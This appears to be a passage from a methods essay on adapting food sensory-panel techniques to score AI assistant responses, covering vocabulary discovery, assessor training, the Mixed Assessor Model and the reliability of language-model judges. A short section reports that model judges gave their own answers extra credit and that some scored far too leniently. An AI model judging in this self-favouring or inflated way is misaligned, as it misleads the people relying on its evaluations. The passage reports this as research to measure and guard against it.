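Researchers have tried using language models to propose words for the vocabulary, because a model can read many thousands of responses, while a panel can read perhaps a few hundred. An early example, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), derived readable principles from people's votes and used AI annotators to test them.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, looked for differences between pairs of models. GPT-4o read both models' answers to a few prompts at a time and proposed axes, such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judged which answer was higher on each axis, and did so twice with the order swapped. For each prompt $p$ in a set $D$, the score $\nu(p)$ is 1 if model A's answer is higher, −1 if model B's is higher and 0 if they tie. The average shows how well the axis separates the models:

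$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D}\nu(p)$$

If model A is friendlier on 60 prompts out of 100, less friendly on 20 and tied on 20, the separability is 0.4. The system discards axes that barely separate the models or that the judges barely agree on. It then looks for new axes in the pairs it still can't tell apart.

Dunlap and colleagues analysed Arena votes and found that Llama-3-70B was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Ten axes that their system discovered identified which model wrote a response 80% of the time, but predicted only about 60% of the votes. Ten generic axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance predicted votes just as well, but identified the model only 72% of the time. The discovered axes were therefore better at telling models apart than at explaining what voters wanted. To check the system against human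 readers, the researchers also ran it on answers from ChatGPT and from people that 200 annotators had already compared. It recovered most of the annotators' ten findings but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts.

Dunlap and colleagues also require that a useful attribute predict users' preferences. Food panels have no such requirement, and a study of individual fit should not adopt it. If half the users love hedging and half hate it, hedging predicts nothing on average, but it is important to measure because users differ on it.

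The toolkit from Findeis and colleagues can discover traits, but its main results use a fixed list of 40. For each pair of responses, a language model picks the one that shows a trait more, and the toolkit compares these picks with people's votes. If they agree on a share $p_o$ of the pairs where both make a choice, the strength of the trait is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \times \text{relevance}$$

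A trait's strength is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, multiplied by relevance, the share of all pairs where the trait applies. In Arena data, "is more offensive" had a kappa of 0.74 but applied to only 70 of 10,000 pairs, so its strength was 0.005. The strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). The toolkit can also compare models. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that ran on Arena was more verbose than the public version, with a strength of 0.97.

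To validate Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels, two of the researchers compared 101 pairs of responses on ten traits without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with them about which response showed a trait more 88% of the time on average, as often as they agreed with each other. For factual correctness, it agreed with them 64% of the time.

Movva and colleagues derived their vocabulary from pairs of responses instead of starting with a list of words. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represented each difference using about four active features from a set of 32. One language model named each feature from examples, and another applied the name to new pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if the second model's labels matched it better than chance, which is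 a good test of whether a definition works for someone who didn't write it.

Across seven datasets, people consistently favoured direct answers and structured formatting, but other preferences varied. Voters preferred responses with jokes on Reddit and Arena but not in a dataset built to train harmless assistants, where jokes counted against a response. Response features predicted votes with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a model whose predictions came without explanations. When voters had written down why they chose a response, their reason matched at least one active feature in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features helpful.

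The closest parallel to a food panel's final test comes from research on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) extracted 318 candidate features from 27,803 records of agents at work. They kept only features that were stable across examples of a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Only 79 features met these criteria, and they fell into six groups. The group names would worry a panel leader, though, because one of them, "responsible", is a word of praise.

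Repeating the discovery step often gives different words. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this about their own system. When Findeis and colleagues ran it on expert and non-expert votes, the two lists had no name in common, although a panel would have merged "Specificity" on one with "Detail and Specificity" on the other. *PersonalBench* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a language model that listed the traits of ten authors' writing three times each. On average, the traits that two lists shared made up 22% of all the traits on either, which for two lists of ten means fewer than four in common. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) found more consistency in a model's internal activity, where 82.5% of style dimensions reappeared across nine runs. It counted two labels as the same if their meanings were similar enough.

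Some proposed patterns aren't real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing methods were false. They instead use half the budget to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new responses. Each pattern gets an e-value, which works like the winnings of someone who starts with one dollar and bets that the pattern is real. With 20 candidates and a 10% limit on the expected share of false patterns, a pattern that survives alone needs an e-value of 200, but if ten survive, each needs only 20. This brought the error rate close to the target but lost 36% of the true discoveries. The researchers recovered some of these by setting the threshold according to the number of patterns actually tested, instead of a maximum fixed in advance. *Automatically Finding and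 Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also separates proposing from testing. A model proposes a difference after reading roughly 20 pairs, and the difference is kept only if it passes a statistical test.

These methods can replace the sticky notes, and the list of words can also include the dimensions that Itzhak and colleagues drew from vibe-tests. People still have to merge the words, define them and write the reference examples.

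### When one person sees something else

A panel reaches a shared vocabulary by dropping the terms its members can't agree on, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to measure individual fit. A user may find some responses "cold" in a way that no panel attribute captures. If coldness drives that user's choices, even perfectly accurate scores for hedging and length will not explain them.

Free-choice profiling avoids this by letting her score responses on "cold" while Daniel scores the same responses on words of his own. Their results are then difficult to compare. Suppose they score three responses from 0 to 10.

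| Response | Marta: waffly | Marta: cold | Daniel: warm | Daniel: thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

Each person's scores place the responses as points on a map, with one axis per word. Generalized Procrustes analysis lays the maps on top of each other as closely as possible without changing their shapes.

The analyst first shifts the scores by subtracting each column's average, because one person may simply give higher scores than another. Marta's points become A (−2, 1), B (2, 1) and C (0, −2), and Daniel's become A (−2, −4), B (−2, 4) and C (4, 0).

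The second is a rotation, which can include a mirror flip. The axes of the two maps stand for different words, so only the distances between points are comparable. A clockwise quarter turn moves Daniel's points to A (−4, 2), B (4, 2) and C (0, −4).

The third stretches or shrinks a map, because some people use more of the scale than others. Halving Daniel's map gives A (−2, 1), B (2, 1) and C (0, −2), which matches Marta's map exactly. The two of them notice the same differences. Her "cold" is the opposite of his "warm", and what she calls "waffly" he calls "thorough", so they feel differently about that difference.

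With real data the maps never match exactly, and there are usually more than two people. The computer looks for the smallest total mismatch

$$\sum_i \lVert s_i X_i H_i - G \rVert^2$$

where $X_i$ is person $i$'s table of scores after the shift, $H_i$ is the rotation, $s_i$ is the stretch and $G$ is the average of all the adjusted maps. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. The computer adjusts each map towards the average, recalculates the average and repeats until the mismatch stops shrinking. It keeps the total size of the maps fixed, because otherwise it could get a perfect fit by shrinking them all to nothing. If people use different numbers of words, columns of zeros make the tables the same width.

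The method makes it possible to compare people who use private vocabularies, but it answers only part of the objection. The average map has no words on it, so an analyst has to name its directions from the words that line up with them, and may read "cold" as unfriendly when Marta meant impersonal. The adjustments can also remove real differences. If Marta finds every assistant cold, the shift erases that, and if Daniel is unusually sensitive to warmth, the stretch may reduce that difference. With few responses and many words, the computer can find a fairly good fit even between people who scored at random, so the analyst should shuffle the responses within each person's table and check that the fit gets much worse.

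Everyone must also score the same responses, so people can't use their own prompts. Only Marta can score "cold", so her map can't include an assistant whose responses she hasn't read.

Her private words are therefore most useful for finding gaps in the shared lexicon. A tester could ask her to score the same responses as the panel on "cold" twice, some days apart, and compare her scores with the panel's scores on its own attributes. If her two sets of scores agree but no combination of the panel's attributes predicts them, the panel should read the responses she found coldest and look for the attribute it missed.

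## Training and checking the assessors, human and machine

Even with a written definition of hedging and three reference responses, ten people may score a new response differently, so the panel leader has to find people who notice small differences, give them practice, and keep checking their scores for as long as the panel runs. Much the same work is needed when a language model does the scoring.

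### Recruiting and screening

ISO's rule of thumb, reported in *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation*, is to recruit about 40 people and select 20 so that 10 can attend each session. The other ten cover for absences and replace people who leave. Companies often think they can't find that many people. *Practice guide for sensory panel training Part 3* (Meier, Bongartz and colleagues, 2020) recommends screening fewer, at least two to three times as many people as the panel needs.

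Screening for a food panel covers colour blindness, gaps in the sense of smell, the faintest taste a person can detect, and the ability to put sensations into words. A common exercise is the triangle test, in which a candidate tries three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time, so each candidate has to take the test several times.

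People who score text don't need a tasting test, but the leader can borrow another exercise, the ranking test. The leader writes four versions of a response with different amounts of hedging and asks each candidate to put them in order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the candidate's order with the true one:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of versions and $d_j$ is the difference between version $j$'s places in the two orders. The right order gives 1 and the reverse order gives −1. A candidate who swaps two neighbours among four versions gets $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 24 chance of getting all four right, so one ranking is not enough to select anybody.

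The leader knows the right answer in this exercise because they wrote the versions. Food panels can do something similar, for example by adding salt to tomato juice. But for most ordinary foods nobody knows an attribute's true strength, so the panel's average score has to serve as the estimate, as Meier and colleagues explain. Text is easier in this respect, because a careful reader can count how many statements a short response weakens.

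### Training and retraining

In a training session, assessors study the definition and the reference responses, score a few new responses alone, and then compare their scores. When two assessors disagree, the leader asks each of them to point to the words in the response that led to their score, then resolves the disagreement using the definition or writes a new reference response. The next test should use new responses, because assessors could repeat the group's decisions on the old ones.

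In an example from Meier and colleagues, 21 assessors took the same triangle test in five sessions over five weeks. They improved over the period and averaged 69% correct. Since the sessions were identical, some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with those particular samples.

*Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* (Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) found recommended training times ranging from 10 hours to over 100. It recommends at least 10 hours, and argues that when to stop should depend on the panel's measured performance. This is sensible, because ten hours may be plenty for learning to count hedges but far too little for learning to judge tone.

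Assessors' scoring also drifts after training. ISO's standard on selecting and training assessors specifies checks twice a year, ideally with weekly participation and monthly meetings, and retraining after a break of six weeks or more. To catch drift sooner, the panel leader can hide a reference response with an agreed score in every session and plot each assessor's scores for it over time. On a Shewhart chart, the leader investigates any score outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the agreed score. A CUSUM chart plots the running total of deviations from the agreed score, so it shows slow change better.

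Suppose the agreed score is 5 and an assessor's scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the Shewhart limits are 3.5 and 6.5. If the assessor starts giving the reference 5.3 every week, the chart will never show a problem, but the running total of differences from the agreed score reaches 3 after ten weeks. The leader needs several references with the same agreed score, because people remember texts they have read.

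An assessor whose scores for an attribute have drifted reviews its definition and references. If that doesn't help, the leader stops using the person's scores for that attribute, or for the whole project. A guide from the standards body ASTM (2018) also bases decisions about remedies on regular tracking of each assessor.

### Four measures of an assessor

Panel leaders check four things:

- discrimination, or whether an assessor gives different scores to responses that differ
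- repeatability, or how closely the assessor's scores for the same response match
- agreement, or how far the assessor orders and spaces the responses as the rest of the panel does
- scale use, or how high the assessor's scores are on average and how widely they spread

One experiment can measure all four if each assessor scores several responses at least twice, without knowing which ones are repeats. Calculating repeatability requires these repeat scores. Some sensory scientists think a single score per sample is usually enough for a well-trained panel, which may be true for estimating the samples' averages.

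The calculation uses analysis of variance, a method that divides the scatter in a set of scores according to its sources. Suppose one assessor scores $J$ responses $K$ times each. Write $y_{jk}$ for the $k$-th score of response $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ for that response's average and $\bar{y}$ for the average of all the scores. Then

$$MS_{\text{response}} = \frac{K\sum_j(\bar{y}_j-\bar{y})^2}{J-1}, \qquad MS_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sum_j\sum_k(y_{jk}-\bar{y}_j)^2}{J(K-1)}, \qquad F = \frac{MS_{\text{response}}}{MS_{\text{error}}}$$

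A smaller error mean square means the assessor's scores are more repeatable. $F$ measures how well the assessor discriminates between responses. If an assessor can't tell the responses apart, both mean squares reflect only the assessor's inconsistency, so $F$ tends to be around 1. Larger values mean that the differences between responses are large relative to that inconsistency.

In this example, assessors A, B and C belong to a panel of twelve that scores four responses for hedging. Each assessor scores every response twice. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two scores are always half a point above and below their average. For example, A gives the first response 1.5 and 2.5. The table shows the averages.

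| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Error mean square | $F$ | Correlation with panel | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | | | |
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the response averages lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the overall average of 5. The squares of these distances add up to 20, so the response mean square is $2 \times 20/3 = 13.3$. Each of the eight individual scores lies half a point from its response average, so the error mean square is $8 \times 0.25/4 = 0.5$, and $F$ is 26.7. With this many scores, an assessor who can't tell the responses apart would get an $F$ above 6.6 only 5% of the time. B's $F$ is just above 6.6, because B's scores differ less from one response to another but are no less noisy within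 each response.

C has the same $F$ and error as A. C is therefore one of the best assessors on the panel by the tests of discrimination and repeatability, even though C's scores are unrelated to everyone else's.

Repeatability can also mislead because, as Meier and colleagues point out, an assessor who gives every sample the same score will have a very low error. The leader should therefore always read the error together with $F$.

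To measure agreement, the leader compares an assessor's averages with the panel's. Correlation shows whether the two rise and fall together, but it gives B a perfect 1, because B's scores are evenly spaced in the right order. The slope also shows how far B's scores spread. If $x_j$ is the distance of response $j$'s panel mean from the panel's overall average, the slope for assessor $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{\sum_j x_j(\bar{y}_{ij}-\bar{y}_i)}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

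In this example the $x_j$ are −3, −1, 1 and 3. B's averages differ from B's overall average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so B's slope is $(4.5+0.5+0.5+4.5)/20 = 0.5$. When the panel scores two responses one point apart, B scores them half a point apart. C's averages differ from C's overall average by 1, −3, 3 and −1, so C's slope is $(-3+3+3-3)/20 = 0$.

ISO's standard on monitoring panels recommends comparing each assessor with the mean of the whole panel. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* objects that this mean includes the assessor's own scores, which makes agreement look better than it is. Leaving assessor C out of the mean lowers C's correlation from 0 to −0.08. The difference is small in a panel of twelve but would be larger in a panel of four.

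### The Mixed Assessor Model

An analysis of the whole panel usually treats a score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the assessor, an effect of the response, an interaction between assessor and response, and random error. The interaction includes every way an assessor's scoring of the differences between responses departs from the rest of the panel's, so it combines B's narrow use of the scale with C's different ranking of the responses, although the two need different remedies.

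Brockhoff (2011), in *Sensometrics for Food Quality Control*, notes that differences in scale use often make up a considerable part of this interaction. The Mixed Assessor Model separates them out. As Kuznetsova and Brockhoff (2016), in *Tutorial for the SensMixed application*, write it, assessor $i$'s $k$-th score for product $j$ is

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + \nu_j + \beta_i x_j + d_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

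The terms are:

- $\mu$, the overall average, which is 5 in the example.
- $a_i$, the assessor's level, or how far the assessor's scores lie above or below the panel's on average. It is 0 for A, B and C. Someone who scored the responses 4, 6, 8 and 10 would have a level of 2.
- $\nu_j$, the product effect, or how far the panel places a response above or below the overall average. It is −3 for the first response.
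- $\beta_i x_j$, the scaling term, where $x_j$ is the panel mean for the response minus the overall average. The $\beta_i$ add up to zero across the panel, so an assessor's full slope is $1+\beta_i$. A has a $\beta_i$ of 0, B of −0.5 and C of −1, and the other nine assessors have slopes slightly above 1 on average to balance them.
- $d_{ij}$, the remaining disagreement, which no stretching or shrinking of the assessor's scores can remove.
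- $\varepsilon_{ijk}$, the error, or the difference between repeated scores for the same response.

The terms add up to each assessor's average for the first response as follows.

| Assessor | Overall average | Level | Product effect | Scaling | Disagreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0 | −3 | +1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | −3 | +3 | +1 | 6 |

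B has no disagreement on any of the four responses, so scaling accounts for everything unusual about B. C's disagreements are +1, −3, +3 and −1. C's scores run from 2 to 8, as A's do, but C's slope is 0. An assessor who gave every response the same score would also have a slope of 0, so the leader has to look at the slope and the disagreement together to distinguish the two cases.

Separating the terms also changes the test for differences between products. The usual analysis compares those differences with the whole interaction, while the Mixed Assessor Model compares them with the disagreement alone. As a result, a few assessors who use a narrow part of the scale no longer make the products harder to distinguish.

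Kuznetsova and Brockhoff illustrate this with data from the electronics company Bang & Olufsen, where eight assessors scored twelve combinations of television set and picture twice on 15 attributes. At first the assessors seemed to disagree about nearly every attribute. Once the model included the scaling term, the disagreement shrank or lost its statistical significance. Many of the assessors had seen the same differences but used wider or narrower ranges of scores.

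*Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*, the paper that set out the model in full, examined 8,619 attributes from 369 sets of food data and found significant differences in scaling between assessors for 45.3% of them. Products differed significantly on 66.1% of the attributes under the model, compared with 60.3% under the usual analysis.

### What to do about each assessor

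Assessor A needs no correction, but the leader should keep checking A's scores on the hidden references, because one good session is weak evidence of how A will perform next month.

The remedy for B depends on the kind of scale. If only the differences between responses matter, as in Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, the Mixed Assessor Model allows for B's narrow range and the leader doesn't need to retrain B. But the hedging scale is absolute. A 10 means that a response weakens all its main statements, so B's 6.5 for a response that deserves 8 is too low. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* notes that removing scaling differences may be inappropriate with such scales. B should practise with the reference responses for 0 and 10 until the ends of the scale become familiar.

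The leader should also check B's slopes for other attributes. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* separates a person's general tendency to spread scores widely or narrowly from their sensitivity to a particular attribute. If B's slope is also about 0.5 for length and warmth, B probably avoids the ends of every scale. If the slope is low only for hedging, B may be missing mild hedges such as "usually", and would learn more from pairs of responses that differ by a single word.

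C's scores of 6, 2, 8 and 4 rank the responses in a different order from the panel's, so rescaling them would not help. The leader should ask C to mark the hedges in the first response, which C scored 6 and the panel scored 2. C may have counted every "if" as a hedge, including conditions that Marta could easily check. C's scores are highly repeatable, so C is more likely to be using a different definition than to be careless. C may also be right and the other assessors may have missed something, so the leader should count the weakened statements before correcting anyone.

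If C has misread the definition, the leader should retrain C and then test C on new responses. If C still disagrees, the leader should drop C's hedging scores but can keep C's scores for other attributes that pass the same checks. The leader should set the exclusion rule before seeing how the assistants compare, to avoid dropping scores because they are inconvenient.

A panel of twelve assessors rating fifteen attributes gives 180 combinations of assessor and attribute to check. *The MAM-CAP table* presents a single table that shows each assessor's discrimination, agreement, repeatability and scaling on every attribute, and marks the assessors responsible for any significant problem.

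### When the model overstates the differences

The Mixed Assessor Model produces more significant results, but that isn't always an improvement. In *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis*, Smilde and Næs (2023) concluded that the model can overstate the significance of product differences when some assessors are less consistent than others, as they are in any real panel. They tested several methods of correcting for scale use on simulated noise and on data from twelve assessors who had scored 14 cheeses. They shuffled the cheese scores to see what values of $F$ each method would produce when there were no product differences.

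An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose three assessors score four responses that contain exactly the same amount of hedging. Two of them give every response a 5, while the third is erratic and gives 2, 8, 5 and 5. The panel means are then 4, 6, 5 and 5. The usual analysis gives an $F$ of 1, which is no evidence of a difference. In the Mixed Assessor Model, the erratic assessor has a slope of 3 and the other two have slopes of 0. Those slopes account for the whole interaction, leaving a disagreement of zero. Even a small difference between the panel means then looks overwhelming, although it came entirely from the erratic assessor's noise.

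The model's confidence limits give some protection against exaggerating the differences between products. In the study of 8,619 attributes, they were wider than the usual limits in 72.6% of cases. *The Mixed Assessor Model and the multiplicative mixed model* (2018) found that they closely matched the limits from a more complex statistical model. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the test of whether products differ at all.

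A panel leader can guard against it with the same shuffling that Smilde and Næs used. The leader randomly reassigns each assessor's scores among the responses, refits the model, and repeats this about a thousand times. If the shuffled scores give an $F$ as high as the real one more than 5% of the time, the result isn't significant at the usual level. Before doing this, the leader should check each assessor's error mean square, because retraining or excluding the erratic assessor would have prevented the problem.

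### Practice falls short of the standards

Food researchers often skip these checks, or at least don't report them. Djekic and colleagues reviewed 174 recent papers from 16 food science journals, describing 179 trained panels. About 12% of the papers validated the panel's training, and 20% reported at least one criterion of its performance. More than 80% didn't report how long the training lasted. For 44% of the panels, the only statement about competence was that the panel "was trained". Twelve papers referred to earlier studies for the details, and those studies often referred to older ones that also had few details.

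The review may make sensory science look worse than it is. It excluded the two specialist journals, *Food Quality and Preference* and the *Journal of Sensory Studies*, because their papers describe methods much better. An earlier survey of descriptive analysis found that fewer than 20% of studies did not report the length of training. Some researchers may also have checked their panels without mentioning it. But readers can't rely on unreported checks, and the problem is worst where sensory testing is a small part of a larger project, as it probably would be if engineers tested AI assistants.

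Research on computer-generated text has a similar record. A survey of 135 papers, cited in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), found that only 18% reported how well their human raters agreed with each other.

### Language models as assessors

Human assessors could not read everything in a study of individual fit. The design with 60 users and three assistants produces 1,620 different responses. Ten assessors reading each response twice, at two and a half minutes per reading, would need 1,350 hours in total. A language model could do most of the scoring, while the human panel scored a random sample of 100 responses in about 83 hours. The sample would show whether the model's scores are good enough to use for the rest.

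The model should go through the same process as any other candidate. Its prompt contains the definition and the reference responses. It scores each sample response several times, each time in a new session so that it can't copy its earlier answer. The leader uses these scores to calculate $F$, the error mean square, and the slope and level relative to the human panel. A model can pass the checks on length and fail them on hedging, so the leader should check each attribute separately. The leader should also record the model's exact version and repeat the checks whenever the developer changes it.

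#### Repeatability

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available models judge the same material three times with identical prompts. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. In another, they chose the better of two conversations. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

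Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the disagreement between the ratings and $D_{\text{expected}}$ is the disagreement chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare attributes. If 5% of responses contain a refusal, two judges who label responses at random in those proportions will agree $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the time.

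The last three columns of the table show how accurately the judges classified the summaries, compared with people's labels. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
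| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of conversation pairs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy by one to three points.

Switching off sampling, the random element in how a model chooses its words, is an easy way to make a judge perfectly repeatable, but it can hide doubtful cases. If a model scores a response 4, 7 and 5 on three occasions, the panel leader can see that the case is doubtful. With sampling off, the model might give it a 5 every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against switching sampling off because accuracy fell, but this is a weaker reason, since the falls were under one point and no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

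Some newer judges are much more consistent. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of Gemma 4. When the models compared the same two responses again, they gave the same verdict 81% to 97% of the time. They were most consistent on mathematics and science, where one answer was objectively right, and less so on open-ended questions.

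#### Repeatable and wrong

A judge that scores consistently may still judge poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, locally run models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 answers three times for overall quality on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave three identical scores for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

Nine people scored the same answers. The correlation with the people's average score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. Both models' scores were also too high, by an average of 23 points for LLaMA and 9.5 for Qwen. The average correlation between any two people's scores was 0.967, so noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap.

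The judges were small, and GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote the answers. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how today's best models would perform. The reason for the gap is more general. If a judge's average score for a response is too high or too low by $b$, and its repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the expected squared error of an average of $n$ scores is

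$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Repeating the judgment reduces only $\sigma^2/n$. For LLaMA, $\sigma$ was about 0.3, so $\sigma^2$ is less than 0.1, while a typical $b$ of 23 makes $b^2$ about 530. A thousand more runs would therefore make almost no difference to the total error. Subtracting 23 from every score would remove the average leniency, but the correlation with people would still be 0.275, because the judge would still rank the answers differently from people.

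Assessor C has the same problem. A model that counts every "if" as a hedge, or gives higher hedging scores to longer responses, will repeat that error each time it scores. The leader can test for the effect of length by adding a few plain statements to a response, which makes it longer without adding hedges. If the model's score goes up, the model is partly measuring length.

Casu and colleagues found a gap between repeatability and agreement in newer models too, but it is smaller than it first appears. The six judges' repeatability ranged from 81% to 97%, while their agreement with people on which response was better ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 after a correction for chance. These ranges can't be compared directly because the repeatability figures have no such correction. When a judge and a person both chose a winner, they agreed between 69% and 75% of the time. Neither measure can replace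 the other, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable judge but among the three that agreed best with people.

#### Leniency and loss of range

*The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies* (2025) describes an assessor whose scores barely varied. Researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 the ingredients of fifteen imaginary brownies and asked it to describe their taste as an experienced taster would. ChatGPT then scored each description for quality from 0 to 10. Every score fell between 8.5 and 9.5, even for brownies containing worm meal or fish oil.

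Nobody baked the brownies, so we can't tell how far the scores were from a human panel's. But the scores spanned only one point on a ten-point scale, which leaves very little room to discriminate between brownies, however they would have tasted. The study also used an old version of ChatGPT. It is most useful as a lesson in choosing the question, because "quality", like "yummy", can't have reference samples. Asking for a bitterness score, with fixed examples of a 2 and an 8, would have been a fairer test of an assessor.

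Level and slope distinguish two kinds of leniency in a model judge. If the judge adds 2 points to every response, its level is wrong but its slope is 1, so the differences between assistants' scores are unchanged. If it gives almost everything a 9, its slope is close to 0 and those differences nearly disappear. Rescaling the scores to spread them out would mostly magnify the noise.

#### Panels of models

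Several models could form a panel, with their average score as the standard for each member. Casu and colleagues had six models score each other's answers and their own from 1 to 10. They compared each judge's scores with the average of the other five, so that no judge contributed to its own standard, and estimated a slope for each judge, much as a food panel would. They also found that five of the six gave their own answers extra credit, four of them significantly, and the average bonus was 0.38 points. A model should therefore not score its own responses in a comparison of assistants.

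The average of several models' scores is a risky substitute for the true score, because the models may share mistakes. In Tiwari's study, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, more than either judge's did with the human scores. If two judges made the same mistakes, comparing them with a panel average that included both would make each look more accurate than it was. A human panel can share a mistake too, but its leader can usually find it by asking the members what they counted. The sample of 100 responses with human scores and the references with known scores guard against shared mistakes among the models.

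### Agreement on description only

Most of these tests asked models which response was better or how good it was, which a panel leader would never ask an assessor. Low agreement with people on such questions is hard to interpret. In the study by Casu and colleagues, the five people's chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.30 to 0.41, and the best model judge agreed with them about as well. Some of the disagreement was probably due to differences in taste.

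Agreement tends to be better when the question is narrower. Haldar and Hockenmaier also looked at summaries rated separately on several qualities. Human experts reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a summary was consistent with its article, but only 0.40 on whether it was relevant. The highest agreement between a model and the experts was 0.73, also for consistency. Agreement on fluency was sometimes worse than chance.

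Food researchers sometimes confuse the two kinds of question as well. Djekic and colleagues found that 15.6% of the papers used acceptance tests with trained panels, mostly ratings of how much the assessors liked the food. This mistake is more tempting with language models, because they can rate anything for overall quality thousands of times an hour.

A panel leader should train assessors, human or machine, to agree on how long or how hedged an answer is, but never on whether they like it. Daniel prefers the long answer about the deposit, so even unanimous agreement among the panel that the eighty-word one is better would not help in advising him.

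## Testing whether a person's preferences are stable

A panel leader checks each assessor against the rest of the panel because they are all supposed to measure the same thing. That check makes no sense for users, whose tastes can differ. If Daniel prefers long answers and everybody else prefers short ones, his choices may still record his taste perfectly. But if he chooses between the same two answers twice, picking the long one on Monday and the short one on Thursday, at least one of those choices is a poor guide to which assistant suits him. Users therefore need repeats as much as assessors do, but each user's choices should be compared with their own earlier ones.

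Gemini 4 Carbon is predicted to win 56% of votes against Kimi K3. Repeating the comparison with the same voters can also show whether they waver or have firm, opposite tastes. If every voter picks Gemini with probability 0.56 each time, two choices by the same voter will match $0.56^2 + 0.44^2 = 51\%$ of the time. If the voters have firm tastes, their choices will always match.

### Four kinds of repeat

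The simplest test is to repeat an item later in the same session without telling the user. This only works if she has forgotten her first choice. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train language models, recommends putting at least 20 other items between the two.

Swapping the two sides also reveals whether a person is choosing by position. Suppose Marta picks the left-hand answer without reading on a fifth of the pairs and is perfectly consistent on the rest. If the tester repeats the pairs in the same order, all her choices will match, and the tester may mistake her habit for a preference. If the tester swaps the sides, only 80% will match.

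The tester can also reword the question while keeping its meaning. For example, "Which answer do you prefer?" can become "Which answer would you rather receive?" Ghafouri and colleagues reject "accurate and complete" as a rewording of "accurate" because it adds a second criterion. The tester should not reword the responses, because their wording is part of what the person is judging.

A second session some days later tests whether the user's preference stays the same when her mood changes, and gives her time to forget her first answer.

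| Repeat | What the tester changes | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the session | Nothing | Inattention, or no real preference |
| Reversed order | The sides | A habit of choosing one side, or little effort |
| Reworded question | The wording | A preference that depends on how the tester asks |
| Second session | The day | A preference that depends on mood, or was never firm |

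Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will still pass all four tests.

People can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. Each person judged three of the pairs twice, with the sides swapped. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, whereas two different people's ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other only 78% of the time. There were only 24 repeats for each question. Rating similarity is also closer to description than to liking, so liking could well be less stable.

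### Searching old data for repeats

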